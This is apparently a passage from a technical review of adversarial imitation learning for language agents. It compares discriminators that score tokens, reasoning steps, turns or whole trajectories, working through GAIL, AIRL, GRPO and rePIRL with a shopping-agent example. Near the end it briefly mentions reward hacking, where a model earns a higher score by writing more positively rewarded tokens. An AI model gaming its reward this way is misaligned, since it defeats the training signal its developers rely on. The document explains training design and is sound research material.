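# Choosing the unit of discrimination for language agents: tokens, reasoning steps, tool calls or whole trajectories

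## Learning a reward by telling expert from learner

A language agent is a large language model that uses tools to work through a task. It writes some reasoning, runs a search or clicks a button, reads the result, and repeats this until it submits an answer or runs out of turns. Imitation learning trains such an agent, called the learner, from demonstrations, which are records of an expert doing the task. The expert may be a person or a stronger model.

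Adversarial imitation learning adds a second model, the discriminator, which learns to tell the expert's behavior from the learner's. The learner's reward for a piece of behavior rises with the discriminator's estimate of the probability that it came from the expert. Researchers developed the method on simulated robots, where a piece of behavior has an obvious meaning (the robot's position at one instant and the force it applies to its joints). Text has no such obvious unit. A discriminator for a language agent can score a single token (the word or word fragment the model writes in one step), a line of reasoning, a turn (the reasoning together with the tool call that ends it), or the whole trajectory from the first turn to the last. The piece it scores is called the unit of discrimination. The choice of unit affects how hard the discriminator's task is, how noisy the reward is, which parts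 of an attempt the training strengthens, and which departures from the expert's behavior go unpenalized.

### Copying the expert, and where it goes wrong

The obvious alternative is to copy the expert. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which roboticists call behavioral cloning, trains the model to predict each of the expert's tokens from everything that precedes it in the expert's record. This takes little compute and needs no environment to practice in. But the model trains only on prefixes (everything up to a given point) that the expert produced. In use, it has to continue from its own prefixes, and after a bad search or a wrong click those may resemble nothing in the training data.

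*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a worst-case figure for the damage from compounding errors. If the learner errs with probability ε at each step, measured on states that the expert visits, and the loss at each step is at most 1, then over T steps the learner's expected total loss can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε. If errors did not compound, the excess would be about Tε. The T² appears because one early mistake can lead the learner into unfamiliar states for all the remaining steps. At an error rate of 1%, the excess could reach 0.25 instead of 0.05 on a five-turn task, and 64 out of a possible 80 instead of 0.8 on an 80-turn task.

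Some problems do reach that bound, but many tasks let the agent undo mistakes, for example with the back button in a web shop. The theory is also less settled than it was. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) re-examines the role of task length for learners trained with the logarithmic loss, which SFT uses.

In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) found direct evidence of drift in language agents that fix software bugs over as many as 80 turns. They embedded the agents' trajectories and found that the gap between learner and expert widened as the turns went by. Some of this drift is in the environment, such as files the learner has edited differently, and the rest is in the learner's own earlier reasoning and tool calls, which it takes as input for each new action. In one rollout in the paper, the learner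 spends 29 turns looking for a bug without finding it. To address the drift, the researchers let the learner begin, handed over to the expert at a random turn, and trained only on the expert's part. Compared with ordinary imitation, this raised the share of bugs fixed on a standard benchmark by a relative 14% for models with 7 billion parameters and 13% for models with 32 billion.

That remedy needs an expert who is still available to answer questions. DAgger, the older algorithm of Ross and colleagues, does too, because the expert must say what it would have done in the states the learner visited. On-policy distillation, one of the methods that *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) compares, likewise needs a teacher model to supervise the learner token by token on the learner's own trajectories. Often only records are available, such as the logs of human shoppers. A reward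 function learned from those records can still score any state the learner reaches.

A learned reward might also let the learner outperform the recorded behavior. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) distinguishes learning how an expert acts from learning why. Inverse reinforcement learning aims at the why by inferring the goal behind the behavior. A learner that has this goal can pursue it past the expert's level. A discriminator doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it produces a reward but is trained only to tell the expert's behavior from the learner's.

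### The adversarial loop

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, gave the method its standard form, known as GAIL. It borrows from generative adversarial networks, in which an image generator trains against a classifier that separates its output from real pictures. The thing in training here is a policy: the rule by which an agent picks its next action, which for a language model means its probabilities for the next token. The loop goes like this:

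1. The learner attempts a batch of tasks, and the trainer records the trajectories.
2. The discriminator trains on these together with the expert's trajectories, moving toward a high probability D on expert behavior and a low one on learner behavior.
3. The trainer converts D into a reward for each piece of the learner's behavior.
4. A reinforcement learning step makes well-rewarded behavior more likely.
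5. The learner makes fresh attempts with its changed policy, and the cycle starts over.

Written as one objective, with s for the state, a for the action and π for the learner's policy, the game is

$$\min_{\pi}\max_{D}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \text{expert}}\big[\log D(s,a)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \pi}\big[\log(1-D(s,a))\big] - \lambda H(\pi).$$

The last term is an optional bonus for keeping the policy varied (H is the policy's entropy), and Ho and Ermon set its weight λ to zero on all but one of their tasks. They also label the two classes the other way round, with D high for the learner. *Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher* (2026) uses the convention above, with D high for the expert.

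With an optimal discriminator, the first two terms measure, up to a constant, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the expert's and the learner's distributions of state–action pairs. The learner can therefore minimize this divergence only by visiting the same states as the expert and acting the same way there. SFT trains the learner only to match the expert's actions in the states the expert visited.

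To turn D into a reward, the usual choice in what follows is the log-odds,

$$r(s,a) = \log D(s,a) - \log\big(1-D(s,a)\big).$$

With the log-odds as the reward, a score of D = 0.8 gives 1.39, a score of 0.5 gives zero, and 0.2 gives −1.39. A perfect classifier's log-odds equal the logarithm of the ratio of how often the expert produces a given pair to how often the learner does. In *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025) separate estimating that ratio from choosing a formula that maps it to a reward. GAIL's original formula, in the convention used here, is −log(1 − D), which never falls below zero. At D = 0.2 it gives a reward of 0.22, whereas the log-odds give −1.39. Such differences can bias a learner toward longer or shorter episodes.

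Ho and Ermon compared GAIL with behavioral cloning on nine simulated control tasks, using expert trajectories of about 50 state–action pairs each. On the hardest task, controlling a simulated humanoid, cloning never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance, while GAIL matched the expert at every dataset size they tried. Cloning did better on one task, a simple reaching arm, where it needed fewer demonstrations.

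GAIL needed about as many interactions with the environment as the experts had needed to learn from the true reward. This is because the discriminator scores the states that the learner reaches, which SFT does not do, but the demonstrations don't show what to do there. A learner stuck on an odd page gets a low reward and has to find the way back by trial and error. Ho and Ermon suggested starting from a cloned policy to reduce the number of interactions, and *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) starts a language agent from SFT in the same way. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) applies the same adversarial training to models that reason in text.

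### Keeping the reward: AIRL

If GAIL succeeds completely, the discriminator can do no better than a coin toss. D is 0.5 everywhere, the log-odds reward is zero everywhere, and nothing remains that could train another agent. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to keep the reward. Their method, AIRL, builds the discriminator out of two parts:

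$$D(s,a) = \frac{\exp f(s,a)}{\exp f(s,a) + \pi(a\mid s)}.$$

Here π(a | s) is the learner's own probability of taking the action, which the trainer can simply compute, and f is a function that the discriminator learns. Put this into the log-odds formula, the denominators cancel, and the reward comes out as f − log π. Maximizing its sum over a trajectory is the same as maximizing f with an entropy bonus, because −log π averages to the entropy of the policy. At the end of training D is again 0.5 everywhere. But now that forces exp f to equal π, and π by then equals the expert's policy, so f = log π_E. What the finished GAIL discriminator has lost, f still holds. (AIRL scores single state–action pairs, since whole-trajectory discriminators gave a signal too noisy to learn from.)

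Whether f is reusable is another matter. Fu and colleagues show that this f is an advantage: how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state. That quantity depends on how the training environment responds to actions, so it may mislead once the environment changes. They therefore split f further,

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s),$$

where s′ is the next state and γ discounts the future. The idea is for g to hold the real reward and for h to soak up everything that depends on the environment. They tried it on a simulated four-legged "ant" that had learned to run, after disabling two of its legs. Retraining on the AIRL reward brought a score of 130.3. The policy that GAIL had learned on the healthy ant scored −58.8 on the disabled one, and training on the true reward gave 315.5. With no change of environment, AIRL and GAIL came out about level.

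The proof that AIRL's learned reward will carry over to a new environment depends on several conditions. One is that any two states must connect through a chain in which each neighboring pair could have followed from the same earlier state. A language agent whose state is its full history fails this condition, because each history has exactly one predecessor. AIRL's discriminator form can still produce a reward for such an agent, but the guarantee no longer holds.

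### A shopping agent in 360 tokens

Choudhury describes two decision processes for a language agent, one nested in the other. In the turn-level process, the state is the history so far and the action is a whole turn (reasoning plus tool call), after which the environment replies. In the token-level process, the state is the prefix and the action is the next token. Most token-level transitions are deterministic, because the new state is just the old prefix plus the new token. The environment affects the state only once the tool call is complete.

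Suppose an agent must buy a waterproof jacket in size medium for under 80 dollars. It takes five turns: searching, opening a result, selecting a size, adding the jacket to the basket and checking out. In each turn it writes about 60 tokens of reasoning, in three lines of 20, and then a 12-token tool call. That makes about 72 tokens a turn and 360 in all. This total excludes the web page text in the history because the agent did not write it.

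| Unit of discrimination | What one score covers | Scores in the trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| Token | a single token of reasoning or tool call | 360 |
| Reasoning step | one line of 20 tokens | 15 |
| Turn | 60 tokens of reasoning and the 12-token tool call | 5 |
| Trajectory | all 360 tokens | 1 |

The 15 reasoning steps cover only 300 tokens. The other 60 tokens are the tool calls, which are the only tokens that affect the website, and they get no score unless the designer counts each call as a separate step. The unit is what the discriminator scores, which can be much smaller than its input. For example, a token discriminator may take the entire prefix as input.

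### From scores to token updates

Whatever the unit of discrimination, training ends up at the tokens, since the token probabilities are what the trainer can change. A policy-gradient method changes them along

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})\Big],$$

where θ stands for the model's parameters, x_t is a token that the agent wrote, x_{<t} is its prefix and A_t is the token's advantage over some baseline. A positive advantage makes the token more likely in that context, and a negative one makes it less likely.

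The baseline has to come from somewhere. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), long the standard method, trains a second network about as large as the policy to predict it. Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops that network and compares several attempts at the same task with one another. Each of the G attempts gets a reward r_i, and

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

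Suppose the shopping agent makes four attempts, and a trajectory discriminator gives them D = 0.80, 0.55, 0.40 and 0.23. The log-odds rewards are about 1.4, 0.2, −0.4 and −1.2, and the advantages are 1.48, 0.21, −0.42 and −1.26. All 360 tokens of the best attempt receive 1.48, including any that were part of a mistake. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) states the same rule for attempts that include tool calls, with a rule-based checker in place of the discriminator. GRPO also clips each update so that no token's probability moves too far, and the *DeepSeekMath* version penalizes drift from a reference model.

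*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that a small spread of rewards within the group makes the advantages larger. Late in adversarial training, when D is close to 0.5 for everything, the differences between attempts may be mostly classifier noise, and dividing by the standard deviation amplifies that noise to the scale of a real signal.

A phrase like "turn-level reward" can leave three separate choices unclear: what the discriminator scores, how the scores combine into a reward, and which tokens receive which advantage. Suppose a turn discriminator scores the five turns of one shopping attempt, and the trainer normalizes the scores against all the turns in the group. The normalized scores are 0.5, 0.5, −1.0, −0.2 and 0.2, with the −1.0 going to the turn in which the agent picked the wrong size.

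The trainer could add up the scores and use the sum, which is zero here, as the reward for the trajectory. If every attempt in the group has five turns, the group's average sum is also zero, so this attempt's tokens all get zero advantage. Or each turn could keep its own score, and the turn that chose the wrong size would take the whole penalty. *DeepSeekMath* uses a third method for reasoning steps, in which a token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores from its own step onward. For the five turns this gives 0, −0.5, −1.0, 0 and 0.2. The second turn, in which the agent opened the product page, is now penalized even though the discriminator gave it a positive score. That penalty is fair if the page didn't offer a medium, but not if the agent misread the page.

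All three cases used the same discriminator and scores but differed in the unit of credit, the piece of behavior that receives its own advantage in the update. The unit of credit can also be smaller than the unit scored. For example, PPO turns a single score at the end of a trajectory into a different advantage for each token, because the second network predicts a different baseline at each one.

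## What a discriminator estimates at each unit

A discriminator's score has an exact meaning if the discriminator is as accurate as it can possibly be. Let x be any piece of behavior, from one token to a whole trajectory, and let p_E(x) and p_L(x) be the probabilities that the expert and the learner produce it. When the training data contain equal numbers of expert and learner examples, x contributes

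$$p_E(x)\log D(x) + p_L(x)\log\big(1-D(x)\big)$$

to the objective that the discriminator maximizes. The derivative with respect to D(x) is zero where p_E(x)/D(x) equals p_L(x)/(1 − D(x)), which gives

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_E(x)}{p_E(x)+p_L(x)}, \qquad \log\frac{D^*(x)}{1-D^*(x)} = \log\frac{p_E(x)}{p_L(x)}.$$

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) proved this for generative adversarial networks in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. If a tool call makes up 8% of the expert's examples and 2% of the learner's, the optimal discriminator output D is 0.8 and the log-odds are log 4, or 1.39. Doubling the number of learner examples in the training data would lower every log-odds score by log 2 and leave the differences between scores unchanged.

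Quality doesn't appear anywhere in this derivation. If the expert misspells "waterproof" more often than the learner does, the misspelling earns a positive reward.

### Adding up a trajectory

Write h_t for the history before turn t, a_t for the turn itself and o_t for the environment's reply. Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, factor the probability of a trajectory τ into the policy's choices and the environment's responses. In the notation used here,

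$$p_\pi(\tau) = P(h_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(a_t\mid h_t)\,P(o_t\mid h_t,a_t).$$

The expert and the learner get the same tasks and the same website, so the P terms are identical for both and cancel when one probability is divided by the other. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, note the same cancellation. That leaves

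$$\log\frac{p_E(\tau)}{p_L(\tau)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi_E(a_t\mid h_t)}{\pi_L(a_t\mid h_t)}.$$

A turn's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so each turn's term splits again into a sum over its tokens. A perfect trajectory discriminator therefore gives the total of the terms that a perfect token discriminator gives separately.

The cancellation fails if the two environments differ. Suppose the expert's logs come from a live shop in the spring and the learner practices on a copy with autumn prices. A discriminator that takes the web pages as input can then identify the learner from the prices alone.

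The sum also determines which token is penalized. Suppose the learner writes in its reasoning that a large will fit better over a sweater, and then clicks on L. Given that sentence, the expert would probably click on L too, so the click's log ratio is close to zero. Nearly all the negative evidence is on the word "large," so a perfect token discriminator would penalize the reasoning and not the click, even though only the click affected the shop. If the designer leaves the reasoning out of the discriminator's input, the penalty moves to the click.

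### Evidence so far, and credit for one turn

A discriminator that scores turns usually needs the history as input, because clicking on L is right for some tasks and wrong for others. With only the click as input, it could not detect that the learner clicks on L in the wrong tasks if the expert clicks on L as often as the learner does across all tasks.

But adding the history changes what the score means. The trainer collects pairs of a history and a turn, some from the expert's trajectories and some from the learner's. The best log-odds for a pair compare how often the expert and the learner arrive at that history *and* take that turn. By the same cancellation as before, this is

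$$S_t = \log\frac{p_E(h_t,a_t)}{p_L(h_t,a_t)} = \sum_{k=1}^{t}\log\frac{\pi_E(a_k\mid h_k)}{\pi_L(a_k\mid h_k)},$$

the evidence accumulated from the start through turn t. AIRL's special discriminator doesn't avoid this, even though its formula contains only the learner's probability for the current action. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) points out that training still pushes its log-odds toward the ratio for state and action together.

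In the shopping example, suppose the learner behaves just like the expert except in turn three, where it picks a size that the expert picks one-eighth as often. The natural logarithm of the ratio of the expert's probability to the learner's for that choice is ln(1/8) ≈ −2.08.

| | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio for the turn alone | 1 | 1 | 1/8 | 1 | 1 | |
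| Log ratio for the turn alone | 0 | 0 | −2.08 | 0 | 0 | −0.42 |
| Prefix log-odds, error at turn 3 | 0 | 0 | −2.08 | −2.08 | −2.08 | −1.25 |
| Prefix log-odds, error at turn 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2.08 | −0.42 |

In turns four and five the learner adds the jacket to the basket and checks out, exactly as the expert would have done from there, but both turns get −2.08. If the trainer averages the prefix scores into one reward, it penalizes the error at turn three three times as much as an equally unlikely one at turn five. The trajectory ratio is 1/8 in both cases, so a trajectory discriminator would output D = 1/9 for both. The extra penalty comes from counting the same evidence three times. It is unrelated to how much damage the error does, although an early mistake may well do more than a late one.

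The trainer can credit a single turn with the difference S_t − S_{t−1}, which is the log ratio for turn t alone. These differences add up to the trajectory's log ratio. They also give positive credit when the learner recovers from a mistake. Suppose that in turn four the learner goes back and corrects the size, which the expert would do 90% of the time after such a mistake and the learner does 30% of the time. The ratio is 3, so the turn gets credit of +1.10. The prefix score rises from −2.08 to −0.98 but is still negative, so a trainer who uses it as the turn's reward penalizes the correction.

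If two successive scores have independent errors of equal size, the standard deviation of their difference is 1.4 times larger than that of either score, though neighboring prefixes share most of their text, so in practice some of the error probably cancels. The 90% in the example is a more serious problem, because an expert who hardly ever picks the wrong size leaves few or no records of what it does afterwards. After that mistake, the discriminator has to extrapolate from histories that don't contain it.

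If an expert can be queried during training, the trainer can avoid the subtraction by taking both the expert's action and the learner's action from the same history. The probability of reaching that history is then the same for both classes, so the score is the log ratio for that turn alone. Ke and colleagues propose this for states that the learner visits, and say that the resulting ratio is far easier to approximate than the ratio for states and actions together. *Forward and inverse reinforcement learning sharing network weights and hyperparameters* (2020) separates the two parts without querying an expert. It trains one discriminator on states alone and uses the result to build another for transitions (a state, an action and the next state).

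### How hard the classification is

Perfect discriminators at different units would agree, but some are much easier to approximate than others. One way to see this is through the Bhattacharyya coefficient, a measure of how far two distributions overlap:

$$B = \sum_x \sqrt{p_E(x)\,p_L(x)}.$$

The Bhattacharyya coefficient, B = Σ √(p_E p_L), is 1 if the expert and the learner behave identically and 0 if they never do the same thing. The best classifier always guesses the more likely source, so with equal class sizes its error probability is ½ Σ min(p_E, p_L). The smaller of two probabilities is at most the square root of their product, so this error is at most B/2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it is also at least ½(1 − √(1 − B²)).

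For text, the overlap B multiplies across tokens. If B is 0.99 at each token, whatever the prefix, n tokens have an overlap of 0.99 to the power n. The tokens don't need to be independent. The environment's replies contribute a factor of exactly 1.

| Unit | Tokens | Overlap | Error of the best possible classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 1 | 0.99 | 43% to 49.5% |
| Reasoning step | 20 | 0.82 | 21% to 41% |
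| Turn | 72 | 0.49 | 6% to 24% |
| Trajectory | 360 | 0.03 | 0.02% to 1.3% |

An overlap of 0.99 means the expert and learner differ only slightly, as when the expert picks each of two words half the time and the learner picks one of them 64% of the time. From a single token, even a perfect discriminator can do little better than guess which of them produced it, so its score stays close to zero. If the same slight preference recurs over 360 tokens, the discriminator can identify the learner almost every time.

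Suppose the learner matches the expert everywhere except at one decision, where their distributions overlap by 0.5. The overlap is then also 0.5 for the turn that contains the decision and for the whole trajectory, so a larger unit doesn't make classification easier. Larger units are easy to classify when small differences are spread throughout the text. Many such differences are source shortcuts, which are features like style, length or format that reveal who wrote something without bearing on its quality.

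These differences also obscure the evidence about the task. In the two-word example, the true log ratio at each token is either −0.25 or +0.33, with a standard deviation of 0.28. If every token is like this and the choices are independent, the total for a learner trajectory averages −14.3 with a standard deviation of 5.2. Picking the wrong size lowers the total by only 2.08. Even with a perfect trajectory discriminator, the ranking of four attempts would depend more on word choice than on whether the jacket fits. Over a single turn, the standard deviation from word choice is 2.3, about as large as the effect of picking the wrong size.

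A trained discriminator becomes less accurate as the two distributions it compares grow further apart. The average log ratio between the distributions is their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (2020) reports that classifiers typically estimate ratios well when the KL divergence is below about 20 nats, and are often severely inaccurate when it is much larger. That figure doesn't come from experiments with language agents, but if it applied to them, the two-word learner would reach the limit after about seven turns of 72 tokens. Over 80 turns, the length of the longest bug-fixing attempts mentioned earlier, its divergence would be about 229 nats.

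*Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (2021) explains the failure with two bell curves, centered at m and −m, whose true log ratio is a straight line with slope 2m. If the curves barely overlap, a finite sample from each is likely to fall into two groups with a clean gap between them. Any steeper line then fits the labels even better, so training pushes the slope toward infinity. In the regime that *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* examined, an exponential increase in sample size reduced the error only linearly.

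A discriminator can also stop learning early because it is already accurate. *Classification Diffusion Models* (2024) describes classifiers that separate images from pure noise so easily that their weights practically stop updating before they learn anything meaningful about images. A trajectory discriminator that recognizes the learner by its punctuation gets just as little training signal for learning about sizes and prices. Its scores saturate, with D close to zero for all the learner's attempts. If the log-odds of four attempts are −20, −21, −22 and −23, GRPO will amplify those differences just as it amplifies the noise near D = 0.5.

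*Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* replaces one easy classification with several harder ones. It inserts intermediate distributions between the original two, trains a classifier on each neighboring pair and multiplies the resulting ratios. Splitting a trajectory into turns follows similar logic, since the expert and learner distributions overlap more on a single turn than on the whole trajectory. But *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) objects that each classifier is trained only on samples from its own pair of distributions and then has to score samples from elsewhere. Turn discriminators have a similar problem. Their most informative training examples come from histories that both the expert and the learner reach, but the trainer also applies the discriminators to histories that only the learner reaches.

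### How many labels a trajectory provides

A hundred demonstrations of the shopping task give a trajectory discriminator 100 expert examples, a turn discriminator 500, a reasoning-step discriminator 1,500 and a token discriminator 36,000. Examples from one trajectory resemble one another because they share the task, the web pages and the writer's habits, so small units have less of an advantage than these counts suggest.

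If any two of the n examples from a trajectory have a correlation of ρ, the standard formula for clustered samples treats them as equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent examples. At ρ = 0.1, the 360 tokens are equivalent to about 10 independent examples, the 15 reasoning steps to about 6 and the five turns to about 3.6. These numbers are only illustrative, since the true correlations will differ from unit to unit. Small units still provide more information per demonstration, but far less than 360 times as much as a whole trajectory. The correlation also makes the measured accuracy too high if the trainer holds out random tokens, because pieces of the same trajectory end up in both the training set and the test set. Holding out whole trajectories avoids this.

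The labels are crude. In the attempt with the wrong size, the trainer labels all 360 tokens as the learner's, even though four of the five turns were what the expert would have done. An ideal discriminator would still give D = 0.5 to behavior that appears equally often under both labels. But a prefix of more than a few dozen tokens may occur only once in the dataset, with only one label, so a real discriminator can reach 0.5 there only by generalizing from similar prefixes. A large model that memorizes its training data will instead attribute tokens to the learner even where they match what the expert would have done. A trajectory discriminator avoids this particular problem because it doesn't have to decide which part of the attempt was wrong, but the trainer still has to decide that when it spreads the reward over the tokens.

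### The case against trajectory discriminators in robot control

In their work on AIRL, Fu and colleagues made the best-known argument for small units, that full trajectories can give "high variance estimates" compared with single state–action pairs. AIRL's predecessor, designed by Finn and colleagues, applied the same discriminator formula to whole trajectories. Fu and colleagues call this design GAN-GCL (generative adversarial network guided cost learning). Finn and colleagues had only worked out the theory, and Fu and colleagues believed that theirs was the first experimental test.

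On four simulated control tasks, they gave each method 50 expert demonstrations and the same number of samples. These are the mean scores over five runs (higher is better):

| Task | GAN-GCL (trajectories) | GAIL (pairs) | AIRL (pairs) | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −261.5 | −226.0 | −204.7 | −179.6 |
| Ant | 460.6 | 1358.7 | 1238.6 | 1537.9 |
| Swimmer | −10.6 | 140.2 | 139.1 | 141.1 |
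| Half-Cheetah | −670.7 | 1642.8 | 1839.8 | 1811.2 |

On the swimmer, the trajectory method did no better than random actions, which scored −11.5. On the ant, it got about a third of the way from random to expert. It came close to the others only on the pendulum, the simplest task.

The comparison isolates the effect of the unit fairly well. GAN-GCL uses the same formula as AIRL and the same size of discriminator network as GAIL, two layers of 32 units, but differs from both in its unit of discrimination. Fu and colleagues attribute its failure to variance and to overfitting, since they found that a discriminator trained over trajectories "easily overfits and provides poor learning signal." The results don't show how much each contributed.

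Some of the premises hold for text. Demonstrations may be scarce, and a trajectory discriminator still gets one label from each. Noise also accumulates over a long text, as the two-word example shows. The premise about overfitting may not hold, because a text discriminator can start from a pretrained language model instead of a tiny untrained network. Pretraining should help it find meaningful differences in a small dataset, but also source shortcuts.

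The case for discriminating between state–action pairs depends on the pairs being small, and for language agents they aren't. A simulated robot's state is a list of positions and velocities. It contains everything relevant to what happens next, and the expert and the learner can pass through similar states many times. A language agent's state is its history. At turn five, a discriminator that takes the full history as input receives the whole trajectory so far, including the stylistic evidence that makes trajectories too easy to classify. To get the benefit that Fu and colleagues found, the designer would have to cut the input down (to the task and the current page, say) or compare turns that start from the same history. The experiment supports small inputs at least as much as it supports frequent scores, and on most text tasks scoring more often doesn't make the inputs small.

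### Matching frequencies or matching whole trajectories

Cutting the input down changes what the learner is trying to match. GAIL's theory is about the occupancy measure, which Ho and Ermon define as

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = \pi(a\mid s)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t P(s_t = s\mid \pi).$$

A policy's occupancy measure is how often it reaches a state and takes an action there, with later visits discounted by γ. If the reward depends only on the state and the action, the order of events doesn't matter, and a policy whose frequencies are close to the expert's will earn a similar long-term reward, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains.

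Ke and colleagues argue that the real goal is to match the distribution of whole trajectories, but estimating that distribution takes many samples because the number of possible trajectories grows exponentially with length. They settle for matching the average state–action distribution instead. They also prove that the divergence between average state–action distributions cannot exceed the divergence between trajectory distributions. Matching the trajectory distribution therefore guarantees matching the average state–action distribution, but the reverse can fail if the state omits information.

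Suppose a shopper wants the agent to read the return policy before buying. The expert reads it on the product page in half of its attempts and on the basket page in the other half. The learner also reads it on each page half the time, but decides independently on each page. If the state is just the current page, the frequencies match and a pair discriminator can do no better than D = 0.5. But the learner reads the policy twice in a quarter of its attempts and buys without reading it in another quarter. A trajectory discriminator would detect both, because the expert never does either.

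When the state is the full history, matching the expert's state-action pairs also matches its trajectories. Ho and Ermon cite a theorem that only one policy can produce a given occupancy measure, so a policy that matches the expert's measure makes the expert's choices after every history and therefore produces the expert's trajectories. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) write out both forms of matching for language models, one over pairs of prefix and next token and the other over complete responses.

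The choice of reward also matters. At the learner's current policy, the gradient of the expected log-odds is the gradient that reduces the reverse KL divergence, which averages log(p_L/p_E) over the learner's own behavior. Ke and colleagues show that this divergence penalizes the learner for doing anything the expert wouldn't but lets it drop some of the expert's habits. In their example, half the demonstrations pass a tree on the left and half on the right. A simple policy that minimizes reverse KL picks one side, while one trained to cover both can steer into the tree. With trajectory scores, a shopping agent that always reads the return policy on the product page gets log(0.5/1) = −0.69 per attempt. The agent that decides independently gets +0.69 when it reads the policy exactly once and an unlimited penalty otherwise.

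A designer doesn't want the learner to match a finite set of demonstrations exactly, though, because, as Ho and Ermon note, the learner could then never visit a state–action pair missing from them. A language agent whose state is its full history would have to repeat the demonstrations word for word. The learner can do anything else only if the discriminator gives similar scores to similar histories, and what counts as similar depends on the discriminator's input and training.

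## Rewards for single tokens: rePIRL and inverse Q-learning

A classifier given only one token can do little better than guess who wrote it. Two other methods give every token its own reward without such a classifier. One learns the rewards by comparing whole responses, each scored by the sum of its token rewards. The other computes the rewards from a model that has finished SFT.

### A token reward learned from whole responses

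Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *rePIRL*, compare whole responses to math and coding problems. Their aim is a process reward model (PRM), which scores the intermediate steps of a solution and not only its result. A network gives each token a reward r(s_t, a_t), where the state s_t is the prefix. The sum over a response, r(τ), then determines how probable that response is in a model of the expert:

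$$p(\tau) = \frac{\exp r(\tau)}{z}, \qquad r(\tau)=\sum_t r(s_t,a_t), \qquad z = \sum_{\tau'} \exp r(\tau').$$

This is an energy-based model. The network can output any numbers, and exponentiating r(τ) and dividing by the partition function z gives a probability. Training raises log p(τ) = r(τ) − log z on the expert's responses.

The trouble is z, which is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are already 10⁵⁰ texts of ten tokens. Wu and colleagues therefore estimate z from responses that the learner writes. Since the learner doesn't write them as often as the model p would, each one counts with an importance weight:

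$$w(\tau) = \frac{\exp r(\tau)}{\pi(\tau)}.$$

The gradient for the reward network, with N expert responses τ_i and a batch of learner responses τ_j, becomes

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \nabla r(\tau_i) \;-\; \frac{\sum_j w_j \nabla r(\tau_j)}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

Each reward update raises the rewards for the expert's tokens and lowers them for the learner's, mostly in the responses with large weights. The policy then trains on the new rewards with an entropy bonus, and the two updates alternate.

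Although the reward is defined per token, this procedure discriminates between whole trajectories and never compares one token with another. Wu and colleagues prove that their objective is equivalent to training a discriminator with D(τ) = p(τ)/(p(τ) + π(τ)), the GAN-GCL formula that failed on most of Fu and colleagues' control tasks.

So the data constrain only the totals. Suppose that picking the wrong size should lower a shopping attempt's total by 2.08. The network can put the −2.08 on the token that names the size or on the last token of the checkout, and the loss is the same. Putting it on the size token is probably easier to learn, because the network doesn't have to carry information about the mistake forward through the text, but the objective doesn't require that placement.

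### What happens to the weights over a long response

If the reward were perfect, exp r(τ) would be proportional to the expert's probability of writing τ, and the weight would be the ratio of the expert's probability to the learner's for the whole trajectory. For the two-word learner, the log weight of a 360-token response would then have a standard deviation of 5.2. If the log weights of four rollouts were spread like four typical draws from a normal distribution, the largest weight would be about 98% of the total. For 72-token turns, it would be about 81%. Wu and colleagues allow responses of up to 3,000 tokens.

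Early in training the weights can be even more uneven. If the new reward network still outputs values near zero, the weight is about 1/π(τ), which tends to be largest for long responses. One of the models started with an entropy of about 0.80. If that is in nats per token, a 600-token response has a log weight about 80 higher than a 500-token one, so it gets nearly all of the weight until the learned rewards offset the difference.

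Wu and colleagues compute the weights in logarithms and normalize them across the mini-batch. This prevents numerical overflow, but the weights stay just as concentrated. Wu and colleagues expect the weights to even out as the policy improves, which would follow if the learner came to match p. In their ablation, importance weighting did better than giving the policy more updates. They don't report how many rollouts effectively contribute to each update.

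rePIRL also replaces the total reward in the PRM's loss with the average per token, to reduce reward hacking. A response can no longer score higher just by containing more tokens with a positive reward. But a bad token in a 360-token response now has 1/360 of its previous influence on the response's score. The weights still use the total, so the loss no longer matches the one in the equivalence proof.

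### The part played by the final answer

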